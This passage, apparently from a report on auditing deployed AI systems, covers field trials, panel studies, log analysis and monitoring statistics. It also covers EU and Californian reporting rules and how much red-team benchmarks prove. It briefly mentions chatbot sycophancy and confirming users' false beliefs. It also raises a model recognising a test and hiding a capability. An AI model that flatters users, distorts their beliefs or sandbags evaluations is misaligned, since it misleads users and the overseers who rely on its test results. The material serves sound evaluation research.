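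Agweyu and colleagues treat the better records as strong evidence that care improved. The Nigerian trial suggests caution, because experts who read the records there also saw an improvement, but the treating doctors mostly did not. A fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better justified. The Kenyan trial also found no significant difference in patient satisfaction or in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever.

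The expert panel thought that the officers often did not use the advice well. It examined 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised its most serious alert. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them, but considered the officers' decisions to follow the advice fully, partly or not at all justified in only 28 per cent. Better advice from a newer model might make little difference if officers keep responding this way.

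Short-term treatment failure is also hard to change. Most patients at a primary care clinic recover whatever the officer does, and the researchers observed fewer failures than they had expected. Deaths and hospital admissions matter more but are rarer still, and simulations indicated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in them. In field tests generally, the outcomes people care about most may be too rare or too slow to measure.

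### What can spoil a field test

Self-selection can bias results in either direction. The developers who left METR's experiment probably benefited more than average from AI, so their absence made it look less useful. When a company asks people to try a new product, enthusiasts are likely to volunteer and make it look more useful. Random assignment does not prevent this, because it happens only after people have agreed to take part. An auditor should therefore record who refuses and, if possible, why.

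Novelty is another problem, because people may pay close attention to a new tool and then stop, or need months to learn how to use it. In the Nigerian study, each health worker saw only 25 to 40 patients, and the Kenyan trial lasted about 12 weeks. Neither study can show what these workers would do after a year.

Spillover between groups makes an effect look smaller. Suppose a tool improves a worker's result by δ, a share a of the group with access benefits from it, and a share b of the control group picks up the same benefit from colleagues. The trial then measures

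(a − b) × δ.

If a tool cuts errors by 10 percentage points, 80 per cent of the group given it use it and 20 per cent of the control group learn its advice second-hand, the measured reduction is six points. In Kenya, officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss patients. A software error also briefly gave some of the control group access to the assistant. Agweyu and colleagues excluded 306 patients who had seen officers from both groups, but could not remove the effect of conversations between officers. Randomising whole clinics would have reduced spillover, but with only 16 clinics the result would have been much less precise.

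If a company replaces the model midway through a test, a randomised comparison still shows the average effect of the versions participants were given, but that average may not match the effect of either version. The problem is worse in a staged release without a control group, because the tester cannot separate the effect of the new model from other changes over time. Researchers should keep the version constant if they can, and record it in any case. Agweyu and colleagues identify their model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial began in April, so either the model changed or the date is wrong.

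A sound result may also not hold in other settings. Penda already audited its clinics and gave staff regular feedback, so the assistant may have had less to improve there than in a clinic without such checks. The Nigerian study took place in the dry season, when few patients have malaria. Advice that leads to fewer malaria tests does little harm then, but it could miss many cases in the rainy season if the model does not account for the season. Auditors can reduce this problem by repeating a test in several places and reporting the conditions on which the result probably depends.

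### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates field tests that providers conduct on certain high-risk systems before putting them on the market. These systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. The provider must submit a test plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law provides otherwise. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, with a narrow exception for law enforcement. The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

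These conditions protect people but rule out some realistic designs. They normally prevent hidden tests like the résumé audits, because participants have to know about the test. Silent running fits the rules more easily because no decision takes effect. The Act also limits a test to six months, with a possible six-month extension, so a provider cannot use one to observe changes that take years.

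## Observation over time: following users and monitoring systems

Researchers can follow the same people to see how years of use change their lives, or keep checking the same system to see how updates change it. A survey of users may find growing loneliness even though their chatbot has not changed, while monitoring may detect a change in a chatbot without showing whether it mattered to anyone.

### Panels, diaries and randomised exposure

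In a panel study, researchers survey the same people at intervals of weeks or months. They can check whether people who used a chatbot more in February were lonelier in June than others who had been equally lonely in February. In a diary study, people answer short questions every day or several times a day. They have less to remember, and researchers can see whether someone felt lonely before opening the chatbot or only afterwards. But frequent questions may make people more aware of their moods or lead them to quit the study.

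In both designs, people decide for themselves how much to use the chatbot, so heavy users may be lonelier for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. In an invented group of 200 people, half have just moved to a new city. The movers score 6 on a loneliness scale and the others score 3, regardless of how much they use the chatbot. If 80 of the movers and 20 of the others become heavy users, heavy users average 5.4 and light users 3.6, a difference of 1.8 points even though the chatbot has no effect. Loneliness may also cause heavy use directly, because people with nobody to talk to have more reason to open the app.

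Randomising exposure removes both problems. If researchers randomly choose who gets the chatbot, the groups will include similar numbers of movers. Researchers can rarely control how much someone uses a chatbot for a year, but they can randomly encourage some people to use it more. Suppose reminders raise average use by 10 minutes a day and average loneliness by 0.2 points. If the reminders affect loneliness only by increasing use, each extra daily minute adds about 0.02 points.

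### A four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and a type of conversation that was personal, non-personal or open-ended, which made nine groups. The 981 people who completed the trial exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers surveyed participants daily and weekly, and measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

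The randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Because the amount of use was not assigned, the trial cannot show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used the chatbot more.

The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, from March 2025, reported effects of the assigned conditions, but the revised version supersedes those findings. Anyone who still cites the trial as evidence that voice chatbots reduce loneliness is relying on a withdrawn conclusion.

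The lack of a significant effect does not rule out a small one. With about 327 people for each type of chatbot, a simple comparison of two types would probably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations but could easily miss one of 0.1. Dropout adds to the uncertainty, since 61 per cent of the 2,539 people who enrolled did not finish. If the chatbot made some people feel worse and they left, the results for those who stayed would make it look better than it was.

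Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it also cannot show whether having one is better or worse than having none. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or, as a control, play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant effect on people's social lives overall. The choice of control group matters too. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which loneliness fell among first-year students paired with a random human peer, but not among those who texted every day with a chatbot designed to act like an "ideal friend". A chatbot can therefore do no measurable harm and still be a worse use of time than talking with a person.

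### Following people for a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, 2,149 people completed at least one survey, but only 979 (46 per cent) completed all four. Participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, for instance for companionship or advice on life decisions.

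The answer depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted more isolation later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that increased chatbot use "led to" emotional isolation four months later. That wording is too strong for an exploratory study in which people chose how much to use chatbots. A panel study can show that one change came before another, but something earlier may have caused both. For example, someone whose marriage is breaking down in March might turn to a chatbot in April and feel more isolated in August, as they would have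 without the chatbot.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who had continued, the number who described their use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

People who used the chatbots intensively at first tended to remain intensive users (a standardised coefficient of 0.43), and those who used them intensively at the second survey reported lower well-being. Multiplying the coefficients for these two links gives an indirect effect of −0.03, so someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower through the link with later use. Initial use had no significant direct link with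 later well-being.

Zhang and colleagues also propose that chatbot use displaces time with other people. More intensive users spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The estimates do not support the abstract's conclusion that this "mainly" explains the link between chatbot use and well-being. For intensity of use, time with other people accounts for −0.02 of the link. The remaining −0.06 was not statistically significant, but it is three times as large.

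The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they also cannot tell whether chatbots reduced it or whether people who already saw few friends turned to chatbots. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, suggests that both could happen, each reinforcing the other. That is plausible, but testing it properly would take at least three surveys, and preferably a randomised change in use.

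Most of the dropout occurred because about 60 per cent of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the site through which the researchers had recruited them. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were also less likely to return, so heavy users with high well-being were especially scarce in the second survey. This could make heavy use and low well-being look more closely linked than they are. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but no adjustment can fully correct for characteristics they did not measure.

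### Analysing logs without reading them

Surveys show how people feel but give only a rough idea of what a chatbot told them. The company that runs the chatbot has the conversations, but they are far too numerous and private for its staff to read. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio, Anthropic's privacy-protecting tool for studying logs, to analyse 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025.

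First, a small model discarded conversations that had little to do with the study, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe" and wrote short descriptions of the behaviour it found. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. This way, researchers could learn that dozens of people had asked the chatbot to write messages to a former partner, without having to see any individual's conversations.

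Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment, which they define as holding inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot that confirms someone's belief in a government plot against them has severe potential to distort their view of reality, whether or not they believe in the plot more afterwards.

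| Finding by Sharma and colleagues | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severely vulnerable user | about 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | under 1% |

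Software development made up about 40 per cent of use, so the overall average is a poor estimate of the risk to someone asking for relationship advice. An auditor sampling a thousand conversations at random would probably have found at most one case of severe reality distortion.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. The estimate applies Claude's rate to another product, although they expect rates to vary considerably between companies.

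When behaviour is this rare, small classification errors matter. The rate of 0.076 per cent corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged just one harmless conversation in 2,000 (an invented rate), it would produce about 750 false cases. When the researchers compared the classifier with human raters, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing. The researchers describe their rates of actual harm as a probable lower bound, since people may never return to say they regret following advice, but false positives could inflate those rates.

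The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain the whole increase.

Different people may have started rating Claude, or people may have started rating it for different reasons, so the rise does not show that Claude became more harmful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering, and a better model then leads to 450 fewer complaints about simple mistakes. The disempowering share of rated conversations would rise from 5 to 9 per cent, even though the number of such conversations stayed at 50.

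Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with the potential to disempower them. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were below average when users had acted against their values, often because the users regretted what they had done. A company that monitored only satisfaction would probably miss the false beliefs, much as OpenAI missed the sycophancy of GPT-4o.

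The main limit of this study is that it treated each conversation separately. If a user asked about a partner's behaviour every night for a month, the analysis could not connect the conversations. The chat histories that Karnam and colleagues collected do connect a user's conversations, but they cover only people willing to donate them. Both kinds of logs also miss people who stopped using the chatbot, and neither shows what would have happened without it.

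Researchers can sometimes trace what happens to a reply after the conversation ends, because some work, such as programming, leaves a record that advice about a marriage does not. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026) studied computer science students who used GPT-4 during a four-month project. For a sample of 150 conversations, they checked whether the generated code reached the students' project, how much the students changed it and how long it stayed there.

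### Repeated probes, incident reports and users' audits

A change in the logs can come from the system, its users, or both. An auditor can separate the two with repeated probes, a fixed set of prompts sent to the system at regular intervals. If the failure rate on the probes stays at 2 per cent while the rate in the logs rises from 2 to 4 per cent, people are probably asking different things. If both rates rise, the system has probably changed, as the ChatGPT-5 endpoint did within two months.

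The auditor should run each probe several times, because one changed answer may be due to chance. The auditor should also keep some prompts secret so that the company cannot tune the system to them. Old prompts become less relevant as people learn to ask better questions and find new uses for a system. The auditor can add new prompts but has to keep running the old ones, or a change in the test will look like a change in the system.

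Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. They may come from users, employees, doctors or journalists, and can include what happened after the conversation, such as an injury or a lost job. But they cannot show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. If reports rise from 10 to 30 in the month after a newspaper story, the harm may have become more frequent, or people may have learned where to report it.

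Users can also test a system together. In 2020, Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces. They posted pictures with a Black face and a white face in different positions and checked which face the preview kept. Twitter later ran its own tests and found a difference in the same direction. Users had noticed the fault in ordinary use, so no outside auditor had to guess what to look for.

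Users who test a suspicion tend to share striking examples and ignore dull ones, so their audits are good evidence that a fault exists but not of how often it occurs. An auditor can then estimate the frequency with a fixed set of probes. User-led audits are also harder to do with a personalized chatbot than with a photo preview, since two users may get different answers because their histories differ.

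### Auditing as continuous monitoring

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating an audit as a statistical problem of monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty. An auditor turns an expectation into a constraint, for example that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in no more than 2 per cent of conversations about symptoms. The auditor then keeps collecting cases from the deployed system and triggers an intervention if the estimated risk of a breach gets too high. The company uses the result to correct the system, and the auditor continues monitoring the corrected version.

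The choice of constraint can decide the result. Vadlamani and colleagues use the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in US courts will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants, meaning that those who did not reoffend were more often classified as likely to do so. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, so a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Both could be right, because when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both standards. Monitors for the two constraints would have given opposite results, even with both working properly.

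Safety is even harder to define than fairness, and evidence may arrive late or never. A chatbot's advice to wait a week before seeing a doctor might look sensible in the log and turn out badly a month later. Corrections also have to be quick once people are using a system, which often rules out retraining the whole model. Vadlamani and colleagues offer a research agenda but do not test a complete monitor on a deployed chatbot.

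### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

A conventional test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the auditor looks at the data once, at a time fixed in advance. An auditor who monitors a chatbot looks every week, and each look is another chance for random variation to trigger a false alarm. Because the auditor stops at the first alarm, later data cannot correct it.

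Repeating a standard two-sided test as data accumulate raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14 per cent after five equally spaced checks, 19 per cent after ten and 32 per cent after 50. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that checking continuously and indefinitely makes a false alarm certain.

An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the auditor checks the results. One way to build such a test is to treat evidence as a gambler's money. The auditor starts with £1 and bets that the system is breaking the constraint, at odds that would give no profit on average if the system were complying. If the money reaches £20, the auditor raises the alarm.

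The chance of reaching £20 when nothing is wrong is at most 5 per cent. To see why, imagine that the auditor always stops on reaching £20. If this happened more than 5 per cent of the time, the average final sum would be more than 0.05 × £20 = £1, even if the auditor lost everything in all other cases. But the bets make no profit on average, so the average cannot exceed the £1 at the start. This argument does not depend on when or how often the auditor looks. In general, for evidence E that starts at 1, never falls below zero and does not grow on average when nothing is wrong,

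P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

This is Ville's inequality. With α = 0.05, the alarm level is 1/0.05 = 20. Zhou and colleagues call such a running measure of evidence an e-process.

Take the constraint that no more than 2 per cent of replies fail, and suppose the auditor wants to catch a rate of 4 per cent. For each failed reply, the auditor multiplies the evidence by 0.04/0.02 = 2. For each acceptable reply, the auditor multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the true failure rate is exactly 2 per cent, the average multiplier is

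0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 0.04 + 0.96 = 1,

so the evidence does not grow on average.

| Failures in the first 200 replies | Evidence | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (2%) | 0.28 | No |
| 8 (4%) | 4.9 | No |
| 10 (5%) | 20.4 | Yes |

A test that lets the auditor look at any time needs stronger evidence to raise the alarm. An auditor who committed to looking once, after 200 replies, could have raised it at eight failures with the same 5 per cent limit. If the true rate is 4 per cent, the anytime-valid test needs roughly 380 replies on average to reach the threshold of 20.

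The test can also react slowly if a system works well for a long time and then gets worse. In this example, after 1,000 replies with a 2 per cent failure rate, the evidence will typically have fallen to about 0.002. If the failure rate then doubles, the auditor may need well over 1,000 more replies for the evidence to reach 20. Restarting from 1 every month would make the test quicker, but each restart brings a new 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues therefore also develop versions designed to detect a change partway through.

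An auditor who monitors many constraints needs a higher threshold. With 40 constraints and an alarm level of 20 for each, there could be two false alarms on average even if the system satisfied them all. Raising the level to 40 × 20 = 800 keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 per cent, but makes real violations slower to detect.

Zhou and colleagues apply the method to audits in which the tester uses early results to choose the next cases. A tester who sees two wrong answers about drug doses, for example, may ask more questions about doses. Because the tester went looking for failures, they cannot use the sample to estimate how often the system fails overall, but they can use it to test the claim that the system performs adequately for every reasonably large group of questions. In the experiments, as few as 20 observations were sometimes enough to reach a conclusion.

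They also test the auditor's claim to have a strategy that will eventually find a failure. If that claim fails, the system has passed this audit, but the result holds more generally only if the strategy was good enough to find any serious fault that existed. A weak auditor can therefore produce a reassuring result with valid statistics. Ville's inequality also does not protect against mislabelled replies or an unrepresentative sample.

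### Who can see what

These methods require different kinds of access, and the people with the most access are often the least independent. Vadlamani and colleagues compare the black-box access of outside auditors with "white-box" access to a system's internals and partial "grey-box" access.

| Who | Usual access | What they can follow over time | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | White-box | Logs, complaints and every change to the system | What users do after a conversation |
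| Regulator | Grey-box or white-box | Documents, logs and incident reports that the law lets it demand | Everyday use, unless it asks for the data |
| Outside researcher | Black-box | Repeated probes, panels and donated histories | Hidden updates, and how typical the donors are |
| User | Black-box | Their own conversations and what came of them | Other people's experience |

A company could also give an independent auditor partial access under contract. The auditor might send the company a classifier to run on its servers and receive only the resulting rates, which would protect users' privacy. But the auditor would need a way to check that the company had run the classifier on the right conversations.

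Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales, so other companies can repeat the study on their own products. Outsiders cannot repeat it on Claude's logs and must trust Anthropic's researchers about which conversations they included. The findings are not especially flattering to Anthropic, which is some reason for trust, but a weaker one than access to the logs would provide.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines. That right does not automatically extend to chatbots, even those with many users.

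### Monitoring and reporting duties

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must normally report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Organisations that use the systems must also monitor them and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

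Since August 2025, the Act has separately required providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable models) to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

In the United States, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, but must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also lets the public report incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will set a 72-hour limit.

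The California law defines critical incidents too narrowly to cover a chatbot that gradually makes millions of people a little lonelier. Critical incidents include injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from catastrophic risks, which the law defines as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or at least a billion dollars of damage.

Since January 2026, another California law, SB 243, has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count will not show how many users in crisis received no referral.

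## When an artificial test is the better choice

An auditor who wants to know whether a new model would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen cannot wait until people are using it, which is when monitoring can begin. Monitoring would also reveal little, because hardly any ordinary users will ask for such help. Sending the model written prompts before its release is the better method, even if the prompts barely resemble everyday use.

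### What can happen and what usually happens

*In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook, defends artificial experiments against the criticism that their results would not generalise to real life. Mook argued that experimenters often don't intend them to. Some experimenters are testing a theory's prediction about what people will do in the laboratory. Others want to show that something can happen, even if it rarely does.

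An artificial test can also strengthen a finding. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in a test where the user states a wish to die in one plain sentence. Real users may only hint at that wish over 50 messages, which makes the danger harder to spot, so the chatbot's failure on the easier test is more worrying.

Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, thinks Mook may have conceded too much, because an artificial observation can be better evidence than a realistic one. Chow's example is a freeway that is wet either because it has rained or because someone has washed the road. Wet streets in a nearby town resemble the freeway, but both explanations could account for them. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are better evidence of rain, even though they look nothing like a freeway, because washing the road is unlikely to wet them.

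The dialect audit of Amazon's Rufus worked similarly. In shoppers' own messages, dialect grammar may often appear alongside typos and missing punctuation, so a high error rate could have several causes. Constructed prompts let the auditors vary these features separately and single out the missing verb "to be".

But Chow overstates the case by treating resemblance to real use as a drawback in itself. The leaves are good evidence because rain would wet them and road-washing would not, and a realistic observation can also distinguish between two explanations. If Amazon restored the missing verb in a random half of shoppers' messages before passing them to the model, it could learn the same thing from real traffic.

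### Naming the setting

Holleman and colleagues object to the demand for realism because it is vague. Psychologists have applied the term "ecological validity" to stimuli, tasks, settings, theories and data, among other things, mostly without defining it, so one reviewer can dismiss an experiment that another accepts. In one study they discuss, pairs baked a cake together and seldom looked at each other. The researchers said they could not generalise about how much people look at a partner in "any given real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues reply that such interactions are not a clearly defined category. People pay attention differently when they bake, sit in a waiting room or browse a garage sale, and researchers should say which situation they want to describe.

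Whether a test setting is suitable depends on the research question. Holleman and colleagues cite Bronfenbrenner's point that an unfamiliar laboratory is a good place to study how young children react to strange situations. The laboratory also makes children more anxious, so it is a poor place to study how they behave at home.

An auditor who takes this advice would stop calling a benchmark unrealistic and say, for example, that it contains no messages from people over 70, who make up a third of a clinic's patients. The company could not dismiss that criticism the way Thorndike dismissed Mills's.

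Once the auditor has named the setting, it is easier to see which claims depend on it. Take two claims about an app that helps children with homework:

- The app can tell a user who has said they are 13 how to get hold of vapes.
- When pupils use the app, it does this in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

For the first claim, the auditor needs one transcript that others can reproduce. The messages can be contrived, as long as a child could send them and the auditor sends them through the app, since a transcript from the API would show only that the model can do it. For the second claim, the auditor needs a sample of what pupils actually write, because the rate depends on how often and in what way they ask.

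Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses odds to compare finding a failure with finding none. If a test wrongly reports a failure in 5 per cent of systems that are incapable of it, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of it by up to 1/0.05 = 20. When the failure is rare, a clean result hardly changes those odds, because a system capable of the failure would probably pass the test too.

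### Testing before release

A staged release reveals harms by letting some of them happen. That may be acceptable for bad restaurant tips, but not for instructions that could kill many people. METR and the UK AI Security Institute therefore evaluate what models can do, and METR explicitly does so before release.

A clean result from such an evaluation is informative only if the testers would have found the capability had it been there. Kaur recommends that they first try their procedure on a reference model known to have it. In an example with invented figures, Kaur imagines a team of experts who can get a dangerous answer from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails with a new model, the odds that it is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were (0.10/0.90). If the two success rates were 90 and 85 per cent, the odds would fall by only a third (0.10/0.15).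 A team that reports breaking nearly every model may therefore have a poor test. Kaur says that almost no laboratory publishes its success rate on reference models. Trying the procedure on a reference model is also unreliable if the new model recognises the test and hides an ability that the reference model does not hide.

Artificial tests also let auditors change one thing at a time, as in the copied conversations where a simulated teenager pushed back in only one copy. Real teenagers who push back probably differ in other ways from those who don't.

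Artificial tests also allow fairer comparisons between products. In real use, products have different users, so a medical chatbot popular with seriously ill people may have worse results than one that people consult about colds, even if its advice is better. Giving every product the same prompts removes this difference, but the set of prompts has to be large. If one model gives harmful replies to 1 per cent of prompts and another to 0.5 per cent, Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, the chance is less than 25 per cent. Even with enough prompts, a model's lead in testing may disappear when people use it, as GPT-4o's did in the medical trial.

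### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a harm occurs in a share p of conversations, independently each time. The chance that n conversations contain no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

When a test of n conversations finds no harm, the 95 per cent upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996, and the rule works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 3,000 conversations without harm, the upper bound is one harm per 1,000 conversations. A system with that rate would still pass such a test about one time in 20. On a service with a million conversations a day, it would cause about 1,000 harms daily.

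Kaur applies this arithmetic to existing benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100:

| True rate of harm | Chance that 520 prompts show none | Chance that 2,100 prompts show none | Prompts needed to reduce the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
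| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

Kaur uses these figures both to criticise benchmarks and to defend them. If a harm occurs in 1 per cent of replies, a few hundred prompts will very probably reveal it, and seven of the eight sets contain that many.

Kaur also concludes that, for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. The calculation compares harm rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, which would produce about five and about three harms in 520 prompts. Finding only one harm is therefore evidence for the lower rate, and finding none is stronger evidence for it. An auditor who finds a failure still has to take it seriously.

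The rule of three assumes that the conversations are independent, but testers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If each request has m versions whose results have a correlation of ρ, a common correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three thousand prompts are then equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 300.

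Testers also have to be clear about whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts (1.2 per cent) produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

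The most serious limitation is that the bound applies only to conversations like those in the test. For example, three thousand harmless replies to exam questions put no bound on harm in conversations about suicide. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries, so the prompts do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such messages to compare them with.

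### Why hard prompts find harms but do not count them

An auditor who cannot run enough ordinary conversations to find a rare failure can test the situations where harm is most likely. In an invented example, one conversation in 10,000 is with a user in crisis, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10 per cent of these and in no others. The overall failure rate is one in 100,000, so an auditor who samples ordinary conversations needs about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure. An auditor who tests only crisis conversations needs 29, because the chance that all 29 pass without dangerous advice is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 per cent.

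To turn the 10 per cent into a rate in use, the auditor needs to know how common such conversations are:

rate in use = πh + (1 − π)e.

Here π is the share of hard cases, h is the failure rate in them and e is the failure rate in all other conversations. If π were one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the harm would be ten times as common, but the test result would be the same. A company can estimate π from its logs, but outside auditors rarely see them. The test's estimate of h may also be wrong, especially if the testers kept only prompts that had made earlier models fail.

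OpenAI compared the results of its usual set of hard prompts with real conversations and found that hard prompts do not reliably indicate whether a harm is becoming more common.

### When people read a score as a forecast

Critics can accept this defense of artificial tests and still object to how people use the results. *Promises and Perils of Experimentation* argues that experiments need not be externally valid when researchers use them to test theories, but that external validity matters when they use them to document phenomena or advise policymakers. Most audits are closer to the second use, because someone will base a decision on them. Mook's argument therefore supports using an artificial test to report a fault much more strongly than using one to certify a product.

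The medical chatbots' scores when tested alone were a good measure of whether the models could name a condition from a doctor's description, but they predicted very poorly what people would achieve using the chatbots. Readers easily mistake such a score for a forecast, since a percentage attached to a product looks like one. They can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a failure experts needed a week to produce happens to users every day.

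A company whose benchmark turns out to be a poor forecast can also use Mook's argument as an excuse, saying afterwards that it only meant to show what the model could do. To prevent this, Kaur proposes that testers register the harms they are looking for, the rates they want to detect and their decision criteria before anyone decides whether to release the model. They should then publish the claim that the result supports. If 520 prompts produced no harm, they would report with 95 per cent confidence that the model causes harm in at most one in 174 such prompts, instead of saying only that they observed none.

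### BenchmarkCards

Raman and colleagues, who attributed the medical chatbots' gap to separate failed assumptions, also propose a way to match tests to claims. A benchmark's makers describe how they built it in a form called a BenchmarkCard. They fill in the form once and need not foresee how others will use the results. Anyone considering a product then goes through the form's questions and notes where the planned use differs.

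Suppose a health service wants to offer patients a chatbot that tells them where to seek care. The chatbot scores 90 per cent on a benchmark of cases written by doctors. (The product and its figures are invented, but the questions follow those of Raman and colleagues.)

| Question | Benchmark makers' answer | Does this hold for the planned use? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | Choosing the right level of care | Yes |
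| Who wrote the examples? | Doctors | No, patients will write their own messages |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Only partly, because patients leave things out |
| Does the model get one message or a conversation? | One message | No, patients will have conversations |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, patients decide where to go |
| What does the score measure? | Share of correct answers | No, the service wants patients to get the right care |

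### One product in five steps

Comparing the card with the planned use is the first step of what Raman and colleagues call staged evaluation. In the second step, the health service collects data on the assumptions it can test with conversations alone. It might ask 400 patients in waiting rooms to describe their symptoms to the chatbot before they see a nurse. The service would then score the chatbot against the nurse's assessment, and nobody would act on the chatbot's advice.

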